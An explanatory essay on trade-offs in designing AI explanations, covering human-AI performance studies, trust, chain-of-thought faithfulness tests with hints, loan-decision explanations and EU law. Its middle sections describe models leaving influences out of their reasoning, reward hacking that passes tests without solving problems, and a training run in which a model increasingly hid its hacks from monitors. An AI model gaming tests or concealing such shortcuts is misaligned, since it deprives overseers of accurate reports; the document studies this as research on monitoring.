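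This is a direct conflict between effectiveness and satisfaction. Someone who wants a quick suggestion for dinner may dislike a program that makes them give their own answer first, even if doing so protects them from bad advice. A company that chose its design by user ratings would pick the version that left people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. The conflict also matters to a designer who cares only about good decisions, because people may stop using a tool they find tiresome.

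These designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental tasks (those with a high "need for cognition," as psychologists call it) more than they helped other people.

### How well do people and AI perform together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. On average, people with an AI's help performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

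When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know more about a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI.

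Explanations had no significant effect on performance compared with either benchmark. This result is less direct evidence than Bansal and colleagues' experiment because most of the experiments were not designed to isolate the effect of explanations, but it suggests the same conclusion.

An update covers experiments with generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the studies and extract the results, and included 420 papers as of October 2026. Again, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison uses a minority of the results, because most experiments did not test the AI on its own.

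This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger improvements over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). That seems to contradict the earlier review, but the explanations may not have helped people judge advice. If an AI is better than its users, explanations that make them follow it indiscriminately will also produce a larger improvement, as happened with the used cars. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the comparison is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Finding out whether explanations improved people's judgement would require separate results for right and wrong advice.

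### Should trust be a goal at all?

If trust leads people to follow right and wrong advice alike, designers might do better to make a system trustworthy and let people decide how far to trust it. The best argument for this is that a designer who aims for trust can gain it with a placebic explanation, without fixing any of the system's faults. Zhang and colleagues object that "enhancing trust for an inferior model is deceiving". To make the system trustworthy, the designer has to fix the faults or at least tell people about them.

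Increasing people's trust is also an unreliable way to change their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's stated willingness to rely on the AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed it, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation. Raising trust scores on a questionnaire may therefore do little to make people follow the AI, even when its advice is good.

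Defenders of trust as a goal can reply that no explanation is complete. A modern AI model can contain billions of learned numbers, and an explanation short enough to read must leave out almost all of them. The reader must trust that the explanation is faithful and that nothing important is missing. Users could avoid this by checking every answer independently, but then they would have little need for the AI. People who rely on the system's answers must therefore be willing to trust it to some degree, as a patient who cannot repeat a blood test must trust the laboratory.

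They can also point out that too little trust causes mistakes, since even a trustworthy system can't help people who ignore it. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of their decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Their accuracy was between 62% and 67%, depending on what they were shown, but would have been 75% if they had always followed the AI's advice.

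Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether people can recognise the system's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people may learn, from random errors. If an AI that is right 75% of the time makes only random errors, a person who is right 65% of the time should accept all of its answers. No explanation of a single answer could improve on that, so the person needs justified trust in the system as a whole, based on something like its test results. If the AI fails on a recognisable kind of case, such as apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the same general trust would lead people to accept mistakes they could have caught.

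Trust is a reasonable goal for explanations when it matches how reliable the system is. Researchers can test for this by giving the same type of explanation to users of an accurate system and users of an inaccurate one. If trust rises by the same amount in both groups, the explanation has increased trust without helping people judge whether their system is accurate.

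## Which goals conflict when a language model explains its own answers?

When a language model explains its own answers, the main conflict is between transparency about what produced the answer and goals that depend on how the explanation reads, such as satisfaction, persuasiveness and trust. An explanation can be effective without faithfully showing how the AI reached its answer. For example, a line drawn through a maze helps people check an AI's solution, however the AI found the route. But a developer looking for a fault, or an auditor looking for discrimination, needs to know what actually produced the answer.

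### Why a convincing reason may not be the real one

Unlike MYCIN, a language model has no rules to print, so it writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) argue in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* that models pick up the habits of human explanations from their training text. People usually name one or two causes and leave out the rest, and they often add an example.

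Kunz and Kuhlmann illustrate this with the question "What is 12/4?" Someone might answer 3 and explain that four people who share a pizza cut into 12 pieces get three each. The explanation helps a child understand division, but the person probably didn't reach the answer by thinking about pizza.

They also had three people examine GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions. At least two of the three agreed that 137 answers contained an explanation. By the same standard, 86 of the explanations had an illustrative element such as an example, 79 listed contributing factors, and none was misleading. But "misleading" meant, for instance, arguing for a wrong answer. The raters were judging whether an explanation was right about its subject, and could not tell whether it was right about how GPT-4 reached its answer.

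### Explanations written before and after the answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which of two laptops to buy and mentions that she likes the first. The chatbot recommends the first. It could explain itself in three ways:

- **Explanation after the answer:** "The first laptop has a longer battery life." The chatbot had already made its recommendation, so this sentence cannot have produced it.
- **Reasoning before the answer:** "She seems to prefer the first. Its battery lasts ten hours and the other's lasts nine. I'll recommend the first." Researchers call this a chain of thought. The model uses it as input when it writes the answer, so it can affect the answer, but the answer may also depend on things the reasoning leaves out.
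- **Summary of the reasoning:** "Compared the battery life of both laptops." Some products show users a summary instead of the full reasoning.

All three are true, but the woman can learn only from the full reasoning that the chatbot may have been repeating her own opinion back to her. The summary leaves this out, though it is what she most needs to know.

Changing a model's reasoning can show whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks, so a model's reasoning may be a much better guide to its answers on some kinds of questions than on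 others.

### Testing faithfulness with a hint

Changing the reasoning shows whether the model used what it wrote. Researchers also want to know whether it used anything it left out. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested this by adding misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their explanations.

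Turpin and colleagues tested models that came before today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. Researchers now test those with a similar method:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they count the hint as having influenced it.
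4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate counts only the answers that the hint influenced:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers with an acknowledgement / all influenced answers

For example, if a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the model's explanation acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count because the hint didn't change them.

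In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. According to Young, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that acknowledged it, so a lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions. A user who takes a long, careful-looking chain of thought as a sign of openness may therefore be mistaken.

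### Results from twelve newer tests

Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models whose developers had published the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. He used 498 questions on academic subjects, and all of his hints pointed to wrong answers. Faithfulness rates averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

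The type of hint mattered as well. These are the results for the five hints that added text to the question:

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
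| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge the two hints that gave a user's or an expert's opinion. These hints most resemble ordinary conversation, since many users tell a chatbot such opinions and few mention a stolen answer key. If the pattern also holds outside exams, a model's reasoning may be least faithful when the user's words have influenced its answer.

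The lowest rate in the table, 35.5%, is also the least certain, because the hint about an earlier conversation changed only 650 of 5,976 answers. Suppose the models would have switched to the hinted answer on 2% of the questions anyway, just because the wording had changed. Then in about 120 of the 650 cases, the hint had no influence for the models to acknowledge. Excluding those cases would raise the rate to about 44%, which is still the lowest in the table.

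### What counts as acknowledging a hint?

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and he defined acknowledgement more broadly.

The definition of faithfulness alone can make a large difference to the measured rate. Young classified every case by two methods. In the first, a program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as faithful, and three language models judged the rest. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The average faithfulness rate was 82.6% by the first method and 69.7% by the second. For the hint about the professor, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%.

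Suppose a model writes, "The professor chose B. I'll work it out myself. The answer is B." The first method counts this as faithful because it mentions the professor. The second might not, because the explanation implies that the hint didn't affect the answer. The first method might be enough for a developer who wants to know which cues the model detected, but one who wants to know what decided the answer needs something closer to the second.

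*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to answer B. The chain of thought would be incomplete, but its arguments would still have helped produce the answer. Human explanations also leave out causes, and we don't usually call them false for that reason.

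This is a fair objection to treating the hint test as a measure of everything in the reasoning, but it is less helpful to the woman buying a laptop. If the chatbot looked up the battery life only because she had said which laptop she liked, an explanation that omits her remark will make the chatbot's advice seem more independent than it was.

The results may also depend on the fact that the hints point to wrong answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, when solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A rate measured with harmful hints may therefore be a poor guide to how a model explains an answer that helpful information led it to.

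### Reasoning that users do not see

Many products show users the final answer but not the full reasoning. Young searched both for words related to the hints. On average, the 12 models used such words in about 87.5% of their reasoning but about 28.6% of their final answers. The gap was widest for some of the most faithful models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers.

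Young suggests that models recognise the influence of a hint and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler reason may be that he told the models to select exactly one answer, and a model that replies only "B" acknowledges nothing. He also looked for acknowledgements only by searching for certain words. Whatever the cause, the developers of these models could often learn about the hint when a user who read only the answer could not.

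Showing users all of the reasoning would take up their time. The median length of the reasoning in Young's test ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model. At about three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, users would need 2.5 to 12 minutes to read the reasoning behind a single multiple-choice answer. A summary would be quicker to read, but somebody has to decide what to leave out, and the details the developer most needs may hold little interest for users.

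### Does more explanation help people judge the answer?

Users often can't test whether an explanation is faithful, but they may still be able to use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the explanations' wording to reflect the model's confidence.

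In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

Improving an explanation's style could make it less useful by hiding inconsistencies. Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1932, then explains that workers finished it in 1935. The contradiction makes the explanation worse to read, but readers can tell from it that something is wrong. If a company trained its model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate, users might be more satisfied but would lose that sign of an error.

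Sources can also mislead readers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer. A citation helps only if the reader opens it, or if its presence depends on whether the evidence is good.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that does some of this checking for the reader. It breaks a model's answer to a question about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the language model 0.44 standard deviations less with this interface than with an ordinary one. But they did not rely on the model significantly less, and they were about as confident. The researchers suggest that greater trust in the interface may have offset the lower trust in the model. With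 so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a real change in reliance.

In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers that a model had written from retrieved documents. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but it was not always the one that people trusted.

Showing people the model's reasoning seems to have mixed effects too. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a study in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could make wrong answers persuasive. It also cites work by Fernandes and colleagues in which people gave more favourable ratings without performing better.

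Newer experiments try to separate these effects. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes whether people can follow the structure of the reasoning, whether they can find the step where it goes wrong, and whether their trust matches the available evidence. People may prefer a format that helps them follow the reasoning but doesn't help them find the error.

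*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of five displays, among them the full reasoning and a summary of it. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, so if a display led people to accept every answer, they would be right half the time. Participants also reported whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, which measures only perceived transparency.

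### What happens when training changes the reasoning

Developers read a model's reasoning partly to check whether the model is doing the task properly. Models sometimes reward hack, meaning they get a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing what the developer intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, the developer can find it and fix the tests.

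It may seem natural to penalise a model for writing about shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Google reports three changes over the course of training:

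| What Google measured | Change |
|---|---|
| How often the model used words related to hacking | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that it did not mention in its reasoning | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen 61% less talk of hacking and might have concluded that the problem was going away, when the solutions suggested it was getting worse.

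It would also be wrong to conclude that the model mentioned 61% fewer of its shortcuts. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the beginning of training, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features means it took 126 over the same number of tasks at the end:

| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the model mentioned only about 10% fewer shortcuts, while the number it did not mention quadrupled. The words could have become much rarer if the model mentioned each shortcut more briefly or stopped writing about shortcuts it considered and rejected.

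Suppose a model gains 10 points by taking a shortcut and loses 4 if it writes about doing so. It then gets 6 points if it mentions the shortcut and 10 if it doesn't. Because the penalty applies only when the model mentions the shortcut, training can favour changing what the model writes over changing what it does.

Google also had a comparable run from after it fixed the problem, when the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty. In that run, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from a single comparison and the effect might be larger or smaller in other models. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

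A company that wants to show users a model's reasoning faces a conflict. Reasoning that is rambling, repetitive or about cheating may be unpleasant to read and reduce users' trust. But training the model to write more presentable reasoning may make that reasoning less informative to the company's developers.

Training only the final answer may not fully remove the conflict. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial settings in which researchers penalised models for mentioning in their answers that they had completed a task by cheating. The models then left the cheating out of their reasoning too, although the researchers had not penalised the reasoning. Real training is more complicated, so the effect may be weaker there.

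### Can unfaithful reasoning still be useful?

A model's reasoning can help developers even when it is incomplete. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o read o3-mini's reasoning as it worked on programming tasks. Even though GPT-4o was the weaker model, reading the reasoning could be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than looking only at o3-mini's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise argues that developers should use and study this kind of monitoring because it shows promise, while accepting that it will miss some misbehaviour.

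Google's figures can show how much such evidence is worth. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its solutions, and never mentions one that it didn't take. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the developer knows there is one. If it doesn't, the chance that the solution still contains a shortcut is

0.1*s* / (0.9 + 0.1*s*)

where *s* is the share of shortcuts that the model doesn't mention. With *s* at 11.2%, as at the beginning of Google's run, the chance is about 1.2%. With *s* at 36.4%, it is about 3.9%. Both are well below the original 10%, so the reasoning is informative in either case. But the developer would miss more than three times as many shortcuts after the penalty, even if the model took no more of them.

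The reply has limits because this calculation requires the developer to know *s*. Google could estimate it only because reward hacking left signs in the solutions. Similarly, the hint test is possible because the researchers know what they added to the question. When a model advises someone on a medical treatment, there may be no independent record of what influenced it, and so no way to tell how much the reasoning leaves out.

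How useful an explanation is also depends on who reads it. A developer who reads a model's stated reasoning for 10,000 answers can learn a lot about the model even if a third of its shortcuts go unmentioned, but a patient with only one answer cannot tell whether the explanation leaves out the reason that mattered.

The reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing reasoning and how well they can control what they write. A model that is good at either can more easily produce reasoning that leaves out what decided its answer. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,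 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were already weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

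## How can designers choose among conflicting goals?

A designer who cannot meet every goal at once has to decide which goals matter most. That is a judgement about people's interests, but a procedure can make it explicit and testable:

1. Name the people whose goals count.
2. Choose a primary goal for each explanation.
3. Set a minimum level for each of the other goals that matter.
4. Predict how the goals will interact.
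5. Test the explanation on the people who will use it.
6. Revise the explanation or the minimum levels, and test again.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank in the European Union refuses a woman a €20,000 loan. A program estimated a 14% chance that she would fail to repay it, and the bank refuses applications above 10%. A loan officer could have overridden the program but did not. The program had counted a €6,000 debt that the woman had already repaid. Without that mistake, its estimate would have been 9%.

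The applicant wants to challenge mistakes, the loan officer wants to decide well and quickly, and the auditor wants to check the lender's decisions. The lender wants to obey the law, keep its costs down, receive few complaints and protect its scoring method from competitors.

Some goals deserve more weight than others. For example, a lender could receive fewer complaints because it makes fewer mistakes, or because fewer applicants notice them. A designer can reasonably count fewer mistakes as a benefit and refuse to make mistakes harder to notice.

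For the letter to the applicant, a good primary goal is scrutability, which means letting her tell the bank that it is wrong, because she is the only one of the four who knows that she repaid the debt. The designer might then set minimum requirements: the letter must name the factors that actually decided the result, take no more than three minutes to read, and reveal nothing about other customers. The designer need not set a minimum for trust, because an applicant who learns that the bank got her debts wrong has good reason to trust it less.

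The officer and the auditor need explanations with different primary goals. The officer's screen should help her make good decisions, so its primary goal is effectiveness. The primary goal of the auditor's record is transparency, because it should show how the program reached each result, even if reading it takes hours.

### A catalogue of side effects

To predict how an explanation will affect everything else the bank cares about, the designer can start from a list of previously reported effects. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) searched 229 papers from several disciplines for qualities of a software system that explanations might affect, then discussed the results with seven specialists in software requirements.

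Their catalogue lists 57 qualities. According to the literature, explanations help 37 of them, harm 7, and can either help or harm the other 13. These are some of the entries that matter for the loan:

| Quality | Effect of explanations | Possible effect at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Help | The auditor can see whether the program made a mistake |
| User efficiency | Help or harm | The officer may reach a judgement sooner, or lose time reading |
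| User effectiveness | Help or harm | The officer may understand the case better, or accept a wrong estimate |
| Privacy | Help or harm | The bank may discover that it uses sensitive data, or disclose such data |
| Security | Help or harm | People may use the system more safely, or learn how to cheat it |
| Trade secrets | Harm | Competitors may learn how the bank scores applicants |
| Adaptability | Harm | When lending rules change, the bank may have to change its explanations too |

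Chazette and colleagues suggest using the catalogue as a checklist when deciding what a system needs, and again when analysing trade-offs. The designer of the loan explanations could go through all 57 entries with each party, keep those that matter, and decide how to measure each possible harm. To measure harm to user efficiency, the designer could time officers with and without the explanation.

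The catalogue shows only the direction of an effect, not its size or how often it occurs. It also draws on claims that were often untested. Langer and colleagues list 78 publications that connect explanations with appropriate trust, and 67 did not test the connection. Of the 11 that did, 2 found supporting evidence, 3 had mixed results and 6 were inconclusive. None of the four publications they list on privacy included a test.

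Some harms in the catalogue may also be avoidable. One entry reports that a system designed to be explainable may have to predict less accurately, but *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) cites growing evidence that transparent systems lose little or no accuracy. The bank can test whether it would lose accuracy by building a simple model and a complex one and comparing their predictions on past loans.

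Chazette and colleagues also offer a definition that helps designers be specific. A system is explainable to a particular person, in a particular context, with respect to some aspect of the system if someone can give that person information that lets them understand that aspect. The bank's program could therefore be explainable to an auditor with a week to study it but not to an applicant reading a letter at home. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition they can apply in practice, which *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still describes as a significant challenge.

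### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

Privacy, secrecy and the risk of gaming limit what an explanation can contain, whatever its goal. If a bank explains why it refused a loan by describing a similar customer who received one, the applicant might recognise her neighbour. If the bank publishes its formula, competitors can copy it.

Gaming is harder to rule out, because applicants can use the same information honestly or dishonestly. A person who learns that debt counts against her may pay some of it off, which makes her more likely to repay the new loan. Or she may move the debt into a relative's name for a month, which improves only her score. The bank could prevent this by leaving debt out of its letters, but then they would no longer name the factors that decided the result. It may be better for the bank to check applicants' debts more carefully.

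These limits can differ from person to person. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can see a formula that the bank keeps from the public.

### What EU law requires

The law can also set minimum levels. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. People have a right to an explanation from the organisation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover both the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

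This duty would fall on the bank, which the Act calls the deployer. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the company that supplied the program would have to provide instructions with the information the bank needs to write an explanation.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include the supplier's duty to provide instructions. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these systems include ones for credit assessment.

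Article 86 still has the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because Article 113 does not list it among the exceptions. But the amendments did postpone the rules that classify a lending program as high-risk, so in December 2026 it is unclear whether a refused applicant can already use Article 86.

Some applicants may have to wait longer. Under the amended Act, if a private lender's system was in use before 2 December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

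Other duties to inform people do apply. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Organisations must also tell people when a system that recognises emotions is operating. The applicant would not learn from either disclosure why the bank refused her.

She may have a stronger claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that people in this position can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company can't meet this demand by supplying a complex formula, but it may be able to do so by explaining how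 different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part. The applicant's rights may therefore depend on how much the loan officer contributed. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also gives consumers a right to a clear explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their credit. The EU was still considering changes to the GDPR when Kowalski wrote in August 2026.

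### Why a lawful explanation may not produce understanding or trust

A lender can meet a duty to explain a decision even if the applicant misunderstands the explanation. Bell and colleagues describe a United States rule that lenders must give a specific reason for refusing a loan. The reasons come from a standard list of codes, such as "U4: Too many recently opened accounts with balances." An applicant given this reason still does not know which accounts the lender counted, how many would have been acceptable, or how long she should wait before applying again.

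The bank would have to test applicants to find out whether they understand the letter. For example, it could ask them which of three changes would have led to approval. An applicant who thinks she needs a higher income, when correcting her debts would be enough, has not understood the decision.

A lawful explanation may reduce the applicant's trust in the bank by revealing a mistake or a policy that she considers unfair. A warm but vague letter might increase her trust without giving her the information the law requires. The bank therefore needs to assess trust and legal compliance separately, for example with a customer questionnaire for trust and a lawyer's review for compliance.

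### Weighing goals or setting limits

Once each possible explanation has a score on every goal, the designer can choose among them in two common ways. One is to add up each explanation's scores, giving more weight to the goals that matter more, and choose the highest total. The other is to set a minimum score for each secondary goal and, among the explanations that meet them all, choose the one that scores highest on the primary goal.

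The scores that Balog and Radlinski collected for film recommendations show how this works. Suppose that effectiveness is the primary goal and the minimum for transparency is 3.0 out of 4. These are the four texts with the highest scores for effectiveness when people saw one film at a time:

| Text | Effectiveness | Transparency | Reaches the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral synopsis | 3.16 | 2.76 | No |
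| Written for effectiveness | 3.12 | 3.37 | Yes |
| Written for transparency | 3.07 | 3.20 | Yes |
| Written for satisfaction | 3.00 | 3.02 | Yes |

The neutral synopsis has the highest effectiveness score but falls below the minimum for transparency, so the designer chooses the text written for effectiveness, which scores highest among the rest.

A weighted sum usually gives the same answer here. If *w* is the weight on effectiveness, between 0 and 1, then

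total score = *w* × effectiveness + (1 − *w*) × transparency

The neutral synopsis scores 0.04 higher on effectiveness than the text written for effectiveness, but 0.61 lower on transparency. If effectiveness has weight *w* and transparency has weight 1 − *w*, the synopsis scores higher overall only if 0.04*w* is greater than 0.61(1 − *w*), which requires *w* to be above about 0.94. A designer who cared nine times as much about effectiveness as about transparency (*w* = 0.9) would still choose the text written for effectiveness.

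The two methods can lead to different choices when the best compromise is mediocre on both goals. Suppose the bank scores three explanations from 0 to 10 on transparency and efficiency. A full scoring record gets 10 and 1, a one-page summary gets 5 and 5, and a single line gets 1 and 10. If the weights add up to 1, the summary's weighted sum is always 5, while the better of the other two gets at least 5.5. The bank would therefore never choose the summary by weighted sum. But if it requires at least 4 on each goal, the summary is the only acceptable option.

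Minimum levels are suitable when success on one goal cannot make up for failure on another. A letter that gives the wrong reason for a refusal is unacceptable however quickly people can read it. Weighted sums make more sense when people would accept a little less of one thing for a little more of another, such as a few more seconds of reading for a slightly clearer summary. They also avoid a sudden cut-off, such as accepting a score of 3.00 but rejecting 2.99.

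Both methods can seem more precise than they are. The difference of 0.04 points between the neutral synopsis and the text written for effectiveness is well within the study's noise. Its margin of error is almost 0.4 points if individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the guess used in the earlier calculation.

The transparency result is also uncertain. When people saw three films at once, the neutral synopsis scored 3.00 for transparency, which would just meet the minimum, and 3.23 for effectiveness, the highest of any text. Designers would then choose the synopsis, so the choice between the two texts depends on how the researchers showed the films.

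A cautious designer could require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, not just the average, to reach 3.0. On the same assumption about the standard deviation, only the text written for effectiveness would pass in the one-film results, with a lower end of about 3.1. The designer could also treat the two leading texts as tied on effectiveness and choose the more transparent one. All of these scores are readers' opinions, so either rule can still select an explanation that people like but that does not help them choose a film.

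### Revealing detail in stages

Designers can sometimes reduce a conflict between goals instead of choosing one over the other. For example, they can show a short explanation first and give more detail only when people are likely to need it.

Springer and Whittaker propose selective transparency. Their emotion detector seemed more accurate with its workings visible to people who were surprised by its estimate, but less accurate to people who were not. They suggest that a system should show its workings when it detects that it has violated a user's expectations.

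Their equation suggests how large the benefit could be. When the program's estimate matches the user's own, the equation predicts a perceived accuracy of 6.99 out of 7 without highlighting and 5.58 with it. When the two estimates differ by 3 points, it predicts 1.77 without highlighting and 3.54 with it. A system that highlighted words only for surprised users would get the higher figure in both cases.

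But Springer and Whittaker did not test such a system. It would also need a way to tell when people are surprised, perhaps by asking them what result they expected.

Selective transparency can also harm people who are satisfied with a wrong result. Suppose the bank's program makes the same €6,000 mistake about another applicant, who still gets a loan but at a higher interest rate. If he expected that rate, the system would not show him the details, and he could overpay for years. Hiding the workings from satisfied users may make a system seem more accurate without correcting its mistakes.

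The bank could avoid this by ordering the stages according to the primary goal. The first page could show every applicant, accepted or refused, the debts and income that the program used. Later pages could explain how much each one changed the estimate. People who stopped after the first page could still find the mistake.

### Separate explanations for separate audiences

The bank can also produce a letter for the applicant, a screen for the officer and a record for the auditor. Bell and colleagues recommend designing an explanation by starting with the people who will receive it. Their example is a program at Portugal's national employment agency that rates unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors use the rating to assign people to help such as retraining. A counsellor may need to know which kind of help suits a person, while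 the person may want to know why the program rated them high-risk.

Job titles do not fully determine what people need. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) points out that two people can use the same house-price program for different purposes. A seller may want to know how to raise her house's value, while an estate agent may want to know why the program's price differs from her own.

Jin and colleagues tested a way to find such differences before building anything. They made cards showing 12 kinds of explanation, such as similar cases, simple rules and the importance of each feature. In interviews, 32 people without technical training chose and sorted the cards for tasks in health, safety, finance and education. The bank could do the same with applicants and loan officers, though it would learn only what they think would help them.

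Separate explanations take more work to write and maintain. If lending rules change, the bank may have to update three documents instead of one. The versions may also contradict one another, for instance if the letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason for refusal and the auditor's record gives her postcode. To prevent this, the bank could produce all three from the same record of the decision and have the auditor compare a sample.

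### Explanations on request

If the bank explains a decision only when someone asks, it saves time for people who do not want an explanation, but people who need one may not ask. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them because of mistakes in their data. If 20% of the refused applicants request an explanation, and those with mistakes are no more likely to ask than the others, only about 10 of the 50 will have a chance to find the mistake.

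Studies of optional explanations can miss this problem. The art recommender experiment, for example, left out people who never clicked the "why" link, so it could not show how the link affected everyone who was offered it. A fair test would include everyone, whether or not they asked for an explanation.

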